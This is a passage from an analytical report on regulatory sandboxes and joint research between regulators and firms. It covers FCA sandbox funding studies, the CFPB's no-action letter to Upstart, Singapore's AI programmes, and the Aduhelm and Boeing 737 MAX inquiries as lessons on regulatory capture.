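The outcome y is either the logarithm of one plus the money that firm f raised in quarter t, or 1 if the firm raised anything and 0 otherwise. Post changes from 0 to 1 when the firm enters the sandbox, so β measures the change in y associated with entry. X stands for the firm's age, the sex of its chief executive and whether it is headquartered in London. The term θ accounts for everything about a firm that stays constant, such as the talent of its founders, τ accounts for whatever affected all firms in that quarter, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

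Cornelli and colleagues estimated that firms raised 14.8% more after entering a sandbox, or about $700,000 at the average deal size of $4.7 million. The chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% over the average of 6.1%. The effect appeared within the first few quarters and then faded.

Taken literally, these two results imply that the average round shrank by almost a quarter, since firms raised money 50% more often but only 15% more in total. A likelier explanation is the use of logarithms to measure the amount raised. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage. Zero also has no logarithm. Adding one to every amount avoids that problem, but the result then depends on the unit. A deal of $4.7 million counts as 15.4 if amounts are in dollars and as 1.7 if they are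 in millions. Cornelli and colleagues got similar results from other methods, including one designed for count data with many zeros, so the effect is probably positive in their sample, but the 15% figure is much less reliable than the 50%.

Cornelli and colleagues dropped 83 deals with a missing or zero amount, so the data probably show no funding in some quarters when a firm did raise money. If firms became more willing to announce the size of their deals once they were in the sandbox, part of the apparent gain in funding would come from increased disclosure.

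The April 2023 revision of *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) adds that sandbox entry had a significant positive effect on survival rates and patenting. Survival is not entirely separate evidence, because a start-up with more money usually lasts longer. Patenting depends less on funding, though lawyers and filing fees cost money.

Cornelli and colleagues also examined why investors put in more money. The gains were largest for small and young firms, about which investors know least, and entering the sandbox brought in more first-time investors and more foreign ones. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less. These results suggest that the sandbox reassured investors and cut legal costs. There is a separate dispute about whether regulators should give firms this kind of credibility.

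### The sandbox or the firms?

Because the FCA tries to pick good firms, a simple comparison of participants with other start-ups would suffer from a selection effect.

To avoid that, Cornelli and colleagues mainly compared accepted firms with each other. The five cohorts entered between November 2016 and April 2019, so a firm accepted early could be compared with one that passed the same FCA selection two years later. The cohorts were mostly alike in age, revenue and past fundraising, although the third had more male chief executives and the fifth had a different share of London firms. Firms were also not already raising more money in the year before they entered.

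They also matched 54 participants with 158 firms that never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, industry, location and chief executive. The results hardly changed. Participants raised 15.1% more, and their chance of raising anything went up by 3.3 percentage points.

This is careful work, but it does not rule out the possibility that firms raised more money because they were about to launch, not because they had entered the sandbox. The timing of entry depends partly on firms, which decide when to apply. The FCA wants firms that are ready to test on real customers, and a start-up at that stage is also likely to be looking for money to launch. The regression would count that money as an effect of the sandbox. The absence of an earlier trend does not exclude this, because a firm about to launch need not have raised more money beforehand. Cornelli and colleagues treat the speed of the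 effect as a sign that acceptance worked like a certificate of quality, but a launch would also produce a sudden jump in funding.

Besides comparing firms that have entered with firms that will enter later, as Cornelli and colleagues describe, a regression of this form also compares late entrants with earlier ones, whose funding was by then falling back from its peak. This makes the late entrants' funding gains look larger. The matched comparison is less affected because most of its control firms never entered.

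The best comparison group would be the firms the FCA turned down. The first five cohorts had 244 unsuccessful applications, all from firms that thought they were ready to test. Comparing firms that only just failed with those that only just passed would remove most of the timing problem. Outside researchers cannot do this easily, because the FCA promises applicants confidentiality, but its own analysts could. The comparison would cost very little relative to running the sandbox for ten years.

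### A second study with a different answer

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same five cohorts and found no gain after entry. It counts 111 participants, while Cornelli and colleagues count 118, probably because seven firms took part more than once.

Hellmann and colleagues paired each participant with a fast-growing company founded in the same industry and year. This let them measure how participants differ from outsiders in general, which they call screening, separately from how participants change after entering, which they call momentum.

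Hellmann and colleagues found some evidence of screening. Participants had 22 employees on average, compared with 11 for their counterparts, and already had about 19 before they entered. They raised capital in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for their counterparts. But the study found no sign of momentum. Participants raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. After adjusting for industry and date, the researchers estimated the change at minus 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They got a similar result when they dropped the counterparts and compared early cohorts with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues had done.

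| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main sample | 56 | 46 for company accounts, 38 for fundraising |
| Outside firms for comparison | 158 | One for each participant |
| Chance of raising capital in a quarter, after entry | Up 3.1 percentage points | Down 1.4 points, not significant |
| Amount raised after entry | Up about 15% | No significant change |
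| Other outcomes | Better survival, more patents | No significant growth in assets, debts or staff |
| Rest of the industry | Not studied | More new companies, more of them raising capital |

Both studies are consistent with sandbox firms being better at raising money than similar firms outside the sandbox, but they differ on whether the sandbox is the cause.

Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from the term γ · X · Post in Cornelli and colleagues' regression, which lets the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics. Unless the researchers centre those characteristics, β is the effect for a firm whose characteristics all equal zero, which here would be a brand-new company outside London with a female chief executive. Cornelli and colleagues found larger gains among young firms, so β could be well above the gain for a typical participant.

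The samples are also small enough for chance to explain much of the gap. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval of about minus 8 to plus 6 percentage points for Hellmann and colleagues' estimate. The 3.1-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues reported falls within that interval. The later study had 38 sandbox participants in its fundraising sample, so it could have missed an effect of the size that the earlier study found.

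Hellmann and colleagues' more original result is that when a firm entered the sandbox, the number of new fast-growing companies in its industry tended to rise two or three quarters later, and the number raising capital rose after four. They think competitors imitate what the regulator has accepted. For instance, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by taking short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a rival platform would then know that the FCA was likely to accept the same arrangement.

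If that is right, it partly answers the worry that joint work favours the firm that takes part. But the evidence is weaker than the "strong evidence" Hellmann and colleagues claim. They tested two outcomes in each of nine quarters, and chance alone would on average make about one of those 18 tests look significant. The FCA may also admit firms from fields that are about to grow, in which case the newcomers would have arrived anyway. If the spillovers are real, they complicate every comparison with outsiders in the same industry. Those outsiders gained from the sandbox too, so both studies would understate what it did for participants.

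### What neither study measured

Investors and customers can want different things, but neither study counted customers' complaints, losses or compensation. This omission is serious because extra capital also helps harmful products spread. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to judge effects on consumers or financial stability.

Neither study looked at the regulator. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* says that the FCA learns from the firms it supports and uses the evidence in policy and supervision, but its examples are vague. Tests by Bourn AI, a start-up that helps small businesses borrow, gave the FCA "insights into the responsible use of advanced data and AI techniques", but the report's account of the case does not say what they were. An economist could check whether later rules fitted participants' products better than those of their rivals, but nobody appears to have done so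 for the sandbox.

A recent cohort offers a better chance. In February 2026 the FCA chose four of 20 applicants to test stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) explains that the FCA wanted to assess its proposed policy in a live environment. This is joint research before rules in the strict sense. Because the FCA had already put proposals forward, outsiders can compare them with the final rules and ask the agency to explain the differences, which they could not do with EASA's work on neural networks. But the four firms include Revolut, a large company with an obvious interest in the final rules, and the other 16 applicants did not get to take part.

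### Upstart's letter and the numbers behind it

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried a lighter arrangement with a single firm, the online lender Upstart. In September 2017 it gave Upstart a no-action letter, in which its staff said they did not intend to take action under fair-lending law over how Upstart's software assessed borrowers. The software used education and employment history as well as ordinary credit records, and such data can disadvantage some racial groups even if nobody intends it. In return, Upstart agreed to test its model and share the results.

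The bureau published some of the results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower (for example, 21% instead of 25%). Approvals rose in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested.

Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the bureau did not replicate them. The traditional model was hypothetical and used standard credit variables without machine learning, so almost any modern lender might have outperformed it. The firm designed its own test, which is close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The figures could still be right, but they compare approvals and prices, which don't show whether borrowers benefited, because a loan benefits a borrower only if she can repay it.

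Upstart received a second no-action letter in 2020. In 2022 it asked the bureau to end the letter so that it could change its model without waiting for a review. Later that year the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew its no-action policy and its sandbox. It said they had not effectively promoted innovation that helped consumers, and that some firms had claimed benefits the bureau never gave them. It had already replaced its Office of Innovation, which processed applications from individual firms, with an Office of Competition and Innovation, which was meant to look for obstacles across whole markets. In January 2025 the bureau issued a new, more restrictive no-action policy.

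The bureau documented its reasons for stopping as poorly as its case for starting. It had five years to compare how often Upstart's borrowers and other lenders' borrowers fell behind on payments, but its published explanation contains no such comparison.

### A British forum

Other joint projects in finance aimed at guidance from the beginning. Latham & Watkins trace British regulators' work on these technologies back to a 2016 inquiry into big data in insurance and a joint 2019 survey on machine learning by the FCA and the Bank of England. In October 2020 the two bodies set up the AI Public-Private Forum, which brought together people from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities. Its members discussed data, the risks of relying on models, and governance, but did not test any products. The forum published its final report in February 2022.

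The Bank and the FCA then issued a discussion paper that October on how existing rules applied to AI. A year later they published a summary of the responses, without policy proposals. The supervisory text closest to the forum's work is a May 2023 statement from the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI models. Model risk was one of the forum's three subjects. However, the authority had already published principles in 2018 for models used in stress tests, and the statement extended them to other models. The forum may have persuaded officials that AI fitted into this work, but they would almost certainly have issued something similar without it.

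### Veritas and MindForge in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both central bank and financial regulator, has worked with firms on AI for longer and in more detail. It began in 2018 by issuing 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, as Linklaters recounts. The principles set out what firms should achieve but not how to check whether they had achieved it. In 2019 MAS therefore formed Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology companies. Its members developed ways to measure fairness in credit scoring and marketing, tried them on their own products and published the methods.

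In June 2023 MAS announced Project MindForge, which grew out of Veritas and dealt with generative AI. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* describes the product of the project's first phase as a risk framework. In the second phase, 24 partners wrote a toolkit, which MAS released on 20 March 2026. It contains a detailed handbook and case studies from the partners' institutions.

By then MAS had written draft guidelines of its own. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) reports that MAS published them on 13 November 2025 and took comments until the end of January. They covered oversight, risk-management systems, controls throughout an AI system's life, and the skills a firm would need. According to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026), the toolkit follows the proposed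 guidelines. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* noted that MAS said the handbook would change as supervisory expectations evolved.

The dates suggest that the regulator set the requirements and the industry then worked out how to meet them, which is less worrying than the reverse. But MindForge had been running for more than two years when the draft appeared, so MAS could have taken ideas from it long before the handbook came out. MAS also had a source that required no consortium. In 2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed their AI models and published the good practices it found.

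MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and take effect a year later, and firms may adapt them to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Accountability, one of the four themes from 2018, is still prominent. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm must answer for AI it buys from a supplier as well as AI it builds. Banks that depend on outside models had little reason to ask for this requirement, so it is modest evidence against the idea that the consortium wrote the rules to suit itself. The freedom to adapt the guidelines is more ambiguous evidence, because it suits both small firms with simple uses of AI and large firms that would like to do less.

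For AI agents, which carry out tasks such as payments with little human involvement, MAS has reversed the order. In July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and financial technology firms that sets out a framework the industry had developed. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), each action an agent proposes must pass a checkpoint, where software verifies that the action is within the agent's mandate and risk limits and records it before the agent proceeds. Firms have tried this in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS intends to consult in 2027 on further guidance. If the proposals closely repeat the industry's framework, that will be better evidence of influence than anything in the October guidelines.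 It will still not show whether the influence was good or bad, since checking an agent's actions before it carries them out is sensible regardless of who proposed it.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA has decided to rely on its existing rules for AI rather than add new ones, so its joint research informs advice on how those rules apply. In AI Live Testing, the FCA and Advai, a British company that evaluates AI systems, help firms test systems they are ready to use in the real market. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each and began work with the first in October 2025. The second cohort started testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year.

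A separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms data, software and computing power for experiments at an earlier stage. It has been far more popular. *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic* (Duncan, 2026) reports 199 applications for the second group, up from 132 for the first. The support from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is useful to small firms, but it also means that the regulator is learning about AI from a programme that an AI supplier helps with.

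The FCA has yet to publish an evaluation of AI Live Testing, so outsiders cannot tell how often the systems failed or whether the tests made them safer. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, instead gives advice through examples of good and poor practice from AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, ordinary supervision and conversations with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists its three main subjects as the treatment of customers (including vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and whether services keep running when something goes wrong.

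Lessons from joint testing have therefore reached a supervisory text within a year of the first tests, much faster than in aviation. It is less clear how much they contributed to it. A House of Commons committee had already recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, so some such document was likely even without the tests. Most of the problems also probably came to light outside the tests. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms, while the two planned cohorts would have contained at most 20.

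That comparison is a little unfair to the tests, because supervisors who visit 200 firms may see only that something is wrong, while engineers who spend months on one system can find out why. The FCA's evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025). It would be much more useful if it identified which advice came from the tests and whether supervisors already knew about the problems that advice addressed.

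## Interviews and official inquiries on capture and legitimacy

The economists who studied the FCA sandbox could count its firms' funding rounds but could not tell what the firms discussed with the regulator's staff. Interviews give some access to those conversations. Official investigators can learn more because they can demand emails and internal files.

### What firms said about the FCA sandbox

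Fahy's doctoral dissertation, *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation*, gives a detailed account from the firms' side. Fahy analysed everything the FCA had published about the sandbox, interviewed 21 financial technology firms and collected questionnaires from 32. Of the firms interviewed, 15 had taken part in the sandbox. All 21 were small or medium-sized, so the interviews cannot show how a large bank would fare.

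The FCA had advertised the sandbox as a "safe space", and some firms expected to test their products without a licence, but they soon learned they needed one. The FCA could require less of firms in a small test, since protecting 50 customers takes less than protecting 5,000. But it could not exempt anyone from British or European financial law, and it had no say over tax or privacy rules. Several firms thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation.

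More than half of those interviewed said the main point of the test was to find out whether their product could be legal at all, ahead of checking that the technology worked. A third of the questionnaire respondents had applied to make sure they complied with the law, about twice as many as had wanted a cheaper or quicker licence. Some firms had too few rules to follow and would not start testing until they knew how the law would apply to them. For these firms, the sandbox came close to joint research before rules exist.

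They also valued the FCA's contacts. Its staff introduced firms to banks, investors and foreign regulators, and sometimes assured a nervous partner that the FCA was content with the test.

Firms rarely got a definite answer. FCA staff gave broad guidance and hints, and the firms did most of the legal work themselves. One firm described having to write the test plan, the test cases and the risk register for a product that had no precedent. Nearly all of these discussions took place before the test began, so a regulator that shortens the preparation to save time may miss much of what it could learn.

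Fahy sees a risk of "legal endogeneity" here, in which firms work out what compliance means and the regulator comes to treat their answer as the meaning of the law. Several firms said that their tests had informed the FCA's position on particular innovations, and an FCA official said in 2018 that earlier experiments had "proved invaluable" when the agency developed a framework for cryptoassets. This is better evidence of a link between the sandbox and policy than the economists had, though it does not show which ideas came from firms or whether those ideas were bad.

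The same interviews also provide evidence against a simple account of capture. Firms said trying to change an actual rule was futile. Several complained that they had to give customers documents on paper, which ruled out fully digital products. They blamed habits that suited established companies and that the FCA seemed unwilling to challenge. If they were right, the firms with the most influence over the regulator were outside the sandbox.

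Firms' trust was also limited to the innovation team. They thought the FCA's enforcement staff were much less open to new technology, and some former participants were nervous about going back to the agency with a new product. An agency can therefore run a friendly and informative project without changing how the rest of its staff work.

Firms outside the sandbox were more critical. One called it a gimmick, and some wanted the FCA to get on with publishing guidance for everyone. Some rejected applicants said they had hoped to solve the legal problems their products raised, but the FCA had turned them down because they could not yet explain those problems or pay a lawyer to do so. Others thought this was a fair test of whether a firm could contribute anything.

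All of these people had their own interests. Rejected firms have reason to complain. Participants have reason to praise a programme that gave them credibility, so their complaints about slow procedures and unclear answers are among the more believable findings. The firms' accounts don't include customers' experiences, which matter most for judging whether the public gained.

### How AI companies influence policy

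Interviews about AI policy cover more than joint research, but they help identify which kinds of influence to look for. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with researchers, funders and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models.

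Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently. The table gives the six channels that came up most often. Its last column applies them to joint research, which Wei and colleagues did not study.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do | Possible form in joint research |
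|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions | Propose which harm to test |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet policymakers in private or at events | Raise pending rules at project meetings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers or lend them computing power | Support the experts who might review the study |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts and publicise good examples | Choose which logs to share |
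| Status | 7 | Benefit from deference to their expertise and fame | Benefit when agency engineers defer to theirs |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for articles and host events with news outlets | Announce the partnership as good news |

The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, not how often the channel changed a policy. The list may also have prompted some answers. The experts could probably observe agenda-setting more easily than, for example, what a company had left out of a briefing, so the order of the channels may partly reflect how visible they are.

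Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as Stigler's theory predicts. Nobody suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes financial regulators did with banks. That is mildly reassuring, but few officials had spent months in a joint project with an AI developer by early 2024. Opinions may also have hardened since. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

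The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them, much as the military does when a civilian questions its statistics. A British expert added that technical debate can exclude groups with a stake in what is really a political decision. Both points apply to joint studies, which consist almost entirely of technical details. A joint study should make the agency better at arguing about those details, but it can also lead everyone to assume that the rules should cover whatever the study measured. One researcher gave the example of companies treating the demographic variety of generated images as the main test of ethical AI, when it covers only a very small part of the harm.

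Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent research funding and earlier access for groups outside industry. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would do much to curb companies' influence, and many thought specific measures could do little about cultural capture.

### Privileges for chosen firms

Critics mainly complain that sandboxes privilege the chosen firms, give false reassurance and weaken consumer protection. Defenders often reply that a regulator can address these complaints by admitting firms under open criteria and publishing what it learns.

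Knight and Mitchell point out in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a sandbox has to offer firms something valuable, and that a benefit to one firm is a disadvantage to its rivals. A participant can win customers while a competitor is still applying for a full licence. It also gets advice directly from the regulator, while the competitor must pay a law firm for a less certain answer. If the sandbox admits only novel products, the second firm with a good idea may not get in, and the firms already inside have a reason to keep that rule.

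When Knight and Mitchell wrote, there was little evidence on whether any of this happened. Fahy's interviews suggest they were right about the advice, but that relief from the rules was a smaller privilege than they feared, at least in Britain.

Knight and Mitchell suggest practical remedies. Australia's first sandbox set fixed conditions, such as a limit on the number of customers and adequate means of compensating them. Any firm that met the conditions could begin after notifying the regulator, so officials did not choose who took part. Utah has to give rejected applicants written reasons, and it counts it in an applicant's favour if a competitor is already in the sandbox. Knight and Mitchell also want regulators to publish the legal reasoning behind their advice, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission often does in its no-action letters, which other firms use as a guide.

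Open criteria work well for a standard exemption that takes little staff time, but less well for a joint technical study, because an agency with a handful of specialists cannot spend ten months with every firm that qualifies. The agency can explain which firm it chose and why, but it cannot avoid choosing. For joint studies, publishing the results is a better way to limit the chosen firm's advantage, since rivals can then use a method they had no part in developing. The results need to be published promptly, however, and Daedalean's second report was not.

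Publication may also deter firms from taking part. Under the FCA's arrangements, a firm whose test fails need not explain publicly what went wrong, so other firms can repeat the mistake. Fahy's interviewees often suggested a network in which former participants could share lessons from failed tests, which would help firms but not the public. Agencies cannot simply insist on more disclosure because they often struggle to persuade technology firms to take part at all, as Fahy notes in *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*.

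### Riskwashing

Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, accuse the FCA's sandbox of "riskwashing", a term they model on greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes when it makes a company's product seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble a real attempt to assess and reduce the risk.

They blame three features of the sandbox. A test on a few well-chosen customers cannot show how the product would affect the financial system if millions used it. The regulator and the firm settle matters in private, which makes it easy to present the risks selectively. And the FCA's staff help to shape the product and its safeguards, so they are no longer independent when they have to judge both.

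Brown and Piroska had to rely on the FCA's publications and on reports by journalists and advisory firms because the sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. The refusal supports their complaint about secrecy, but it also left them without evidence on individual products. They explain how the sandbox could make a dangerous product look safe, but they do not identify a case where this happened.

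Fahy's interviews fill part of this gap. Some firms said that acceptance into the sandbox was enough for others to see them as legitimate, which fits the funding gains that Cornelli and colleagues found. Investors and banks were therefore treating participation as a seal of approval, though nobody has yet checked whether the firms deserved it.

Many sandboxes require participants to state that the regulator does not endorse them. A disclaimer may stop customers from being misled, but an experienced investor will still reasonably infer that the regulator has examined the firm and found no serious problems. Publishing the conditions and results of each test would help more, because outsiders could see how little a six-month trial had covered. Neither measure restores the independence of staff who helped to design the product, so someone else has to judge it.

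This part of the criticism also applies to joint technical studies. EASA's engineers helped develop the method Daedalean would use to argue that its networks were safe. If the same people later assess PilotEye, they will partly be assessing their own work.

### Consumer protection and what regulators learn

In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) reviews ten years of financial sandboxes and finds evidence that they help participating firms, but none that they have improved regulation or benefited anyone else. Her main concern is that they relax rules that protect the public. Supporters accept that risk because they expect better products and better-informed regulators in return, but she doubts that sandboxes deliver either.

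In her view, regulators learn from an unrepresentative group of firms. They learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about those that claim the law does not apply to them. An agency that has chosen a firm also becomes a "cheerleader" for it and may not want to share awkward findings with other regulators. An attempt to run tests across several countries attracted 38 applications. Nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Those low numbers may reflect the difficulty of satisfying several regulators at once as much as any reluctance to share.

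Her most specific evidence on consumers comes from law professor Doug Sarro's research on cryptocurrency trading platforms. Canadian regulators kept platforms under special sandbox terms long after the platforms had supposedly left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after customers had been harmed enough to attract public attention. This is worrying because the main purpose of a sandbox is supposed to be spotting unfamiliar risks.

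The FCA would reply that it never lowered its standards and that participants must be able to compensate anyone they harm. Published criteria and results would let outsiders check this. Allen accepts that careful design can reduce some of the dangers, but wants regulators to ask first whether they need a sandbox. She cites a 2019 report by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and a United Nations office for financial inclusion. It concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had badly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would take.

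Her argument therefore partly supports other kinds of joint research. If agencies can learn about a technology without relaxing the law, as she maintains, a study like EASA's, which gave Daedalean no exemptions, avoids her main objection. Her concerns about cheerleading and skewed learning still apply, the latter especially because one firm is an even less representative sample than a cohort.

### Aducanumab and the FDA's working group with Biogen

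The FDA's work with Biogen on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, left one of the most complete public records of any joint project between a regulator and a company. Congressional staff spent 18 months on the case and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents for *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees.

Aducanumab targets amyloid plaques, which build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019, Biogen announced that it was stopping both late-stage trials of the drug because an interim analysis had indicated they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later, at a neurology conference, the company's head of research shared findings from the trials with the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, who suggested a formal meeting. In June, the agency and the company set up a working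 group to examine the data together.

In the year from July 2019, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. These included more than 40 working-group meetings, and the FDA did not document some of them as its own procedures required. A further 66 calls and email exchanges within subgroups went unrecorded. The full number of contacts is unknown because the FDA kept no clear record of informal ones. The health department's inspector general later found only 13 meetings with Biogen in the agency's records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*.

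The FDA then had to consult its outside advisers, and it wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen for their November 2020 meeting. The agency had previously done this only for cancer drugs that had broad support, but here its own statisticians thought the trial results were inconsistent. The joint format gave Biogen an early view of the agency's responses and guidance on how to write its own sections. In October, FDA staff asked the company to move a paragraph that the agency had drafted into Biogen's part of the document, where an adviser would have taken it for the company's opinion.

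None of the advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval. The FDA kept considering it until April 2021, when a council of the agency's own experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug without proof that it benefits patients if it improves another measure thought to predict a benefit, in this case the reduction in plaque. After reviewing the drug for accelerated approval for about three weeks, the FDA approved it on 7 June. The label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested the drug only on people in the early stages. Some Biogen managers had doubts about such a broad label, but the company did not plan to object.

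The FDA's internal review had concluded in May 2021 that the contacts before the advisers' meeting were appropriate, though they "exceeded the norm in some respects", and that the joint document was a mistake given the disagreement inside the agency. After the congressional report, the FDA defended close contact in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022): "It is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies." It also told Good Morning America that it had begun making changes in line with the committees' recommendations, which included keeping proper records of every substantive contact and setting a protocol for joint briefing documents. Biogen stood by its conduct. It took the drug off the market in January 2024, AJMC (2025) reports.

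The FDA was right that it has to talk to companies. The committees' summary does not give a comparable figure for an uncontroversial drug, so it is hard to judge whether 115 contacts with Biogen was excessive. The joint document is stronger evidence because the harm is easy to follow. The agency's neuroscience office settled on a position with Biogen before its own colleagues had agreed, and the advisers then received a text that did not adequately represent the statisticians' objections.

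By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is strong on the first two parts. The law's requirement for evidence of effectiveness defines the public interest, and the FDA moved away from it when it changed the basis for approval. Proof that Biogen caused the change is weaker. An FDA official suggested the first formal meeting, and the agency changed course after its own experts had objected. Officials may have become committed to the drug because they badly wanted a treatment for a terrible disease. Under the broader definition, which needs no proof of intent, it is fair to call this capture.

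### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The regulator had too little contact with the engineering work on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who check compliance on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. The FAA does this because it has far too few engineers to check everything itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing, including safety work on the system that contained MCAS.

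An investigation by the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that important facts about Boeing's MCAS software had not reached the FAA staff who needed them. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA officials kept working from what they knew of the weaker version. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this session. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.

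Congress changed the law in December 2020 but still lets manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA must now approve each of these employees, and company managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties. The law also limits the FAA's ability to delegate the review of new and critical design features before it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command.

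### What carries over to research before rules

Unlike joint research, both cases involved a pending decision about a product. Biogen thought Aduhelm might eventually earn $18 billion a year, and Boeing needed a certificate before it could deliver any aircraft. Every finding in the shared work affected the prospects of approval. EASA's contracts with Daedalean could not lead directly to a certificate, so there was less reason to hurry or slant results, though the company still hoped to sell the system one day.

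Rules also already existed, so investigators could compare the FDA's conduct with its own record-keeping procedures and Boeing's design with the certification standards. If an agency and a developer drift into a poor method before there are any rules, they break none, and an investigator would have much less to judge them against.

The problem with joint authorship carries over most directly. EASA and Daedalean wrote up their traffic study together, so a reader would not know if one of EASA's specialists disagreed with a conclusion. The problem with unrecorded contacts also carries over, because an agency without a full record cannot show that its relations with a developer were proper, even if they were.

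The 737 MAX case also shows that a regulator's knowledge can go out of date. Boeing built a different version of MCAS from the one the FAA had learned about. A joint study can fail in the same way if the developer changes the product after the study ends and nobody tells the agency. AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft manufacturers do.

The two cases support different conclusions about how closely an agency should work with a company. The FDA's neuroscience staff worked so closely with Biogen that they lost touch with their own statisticians. FAA engineers were not involved enough in the work on MCAS to see how the system had changed, and they might have spotted the danger if they had tested it alongside Boeing's staff. Joint research could have helped the FAA, provided that someone outside the project also reviewed the results.

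### What inquiries can prove

An inquiry can establish who knew what, who wrote which paragraph and when an agency changed its position, in detail that no interview study or regression can match. But Congress investigates disasters and scandals, so its reports cannot show how often close collaboration goes wrong. Dozens of other drug companies may have met with the FDA just as often and received sound decisions.

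The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 24 drugs in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) and found cause for concern in three, including Aduhelm. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the review did not uncover wrongdoing or a systemic problem. The FDA accepted a recommendation to keep better records of its contacts with companies but rejected one to send more applications to its council on accelerated approval.

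Three out of 24 is not an estimate of how common such problems are. According to AJMC, the investigators chose ten of the drugs because interviewees had raised concerns about them, and picked the other 14 at random from the rest of the 278 drugs approved by this route. Even if none of those 14 had problems, the true rate among the drugs they were drawn from could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The review also covered accelerated approvals in general and did not compare drugs on which the FDA had worked closely with the company against those on which it had not.

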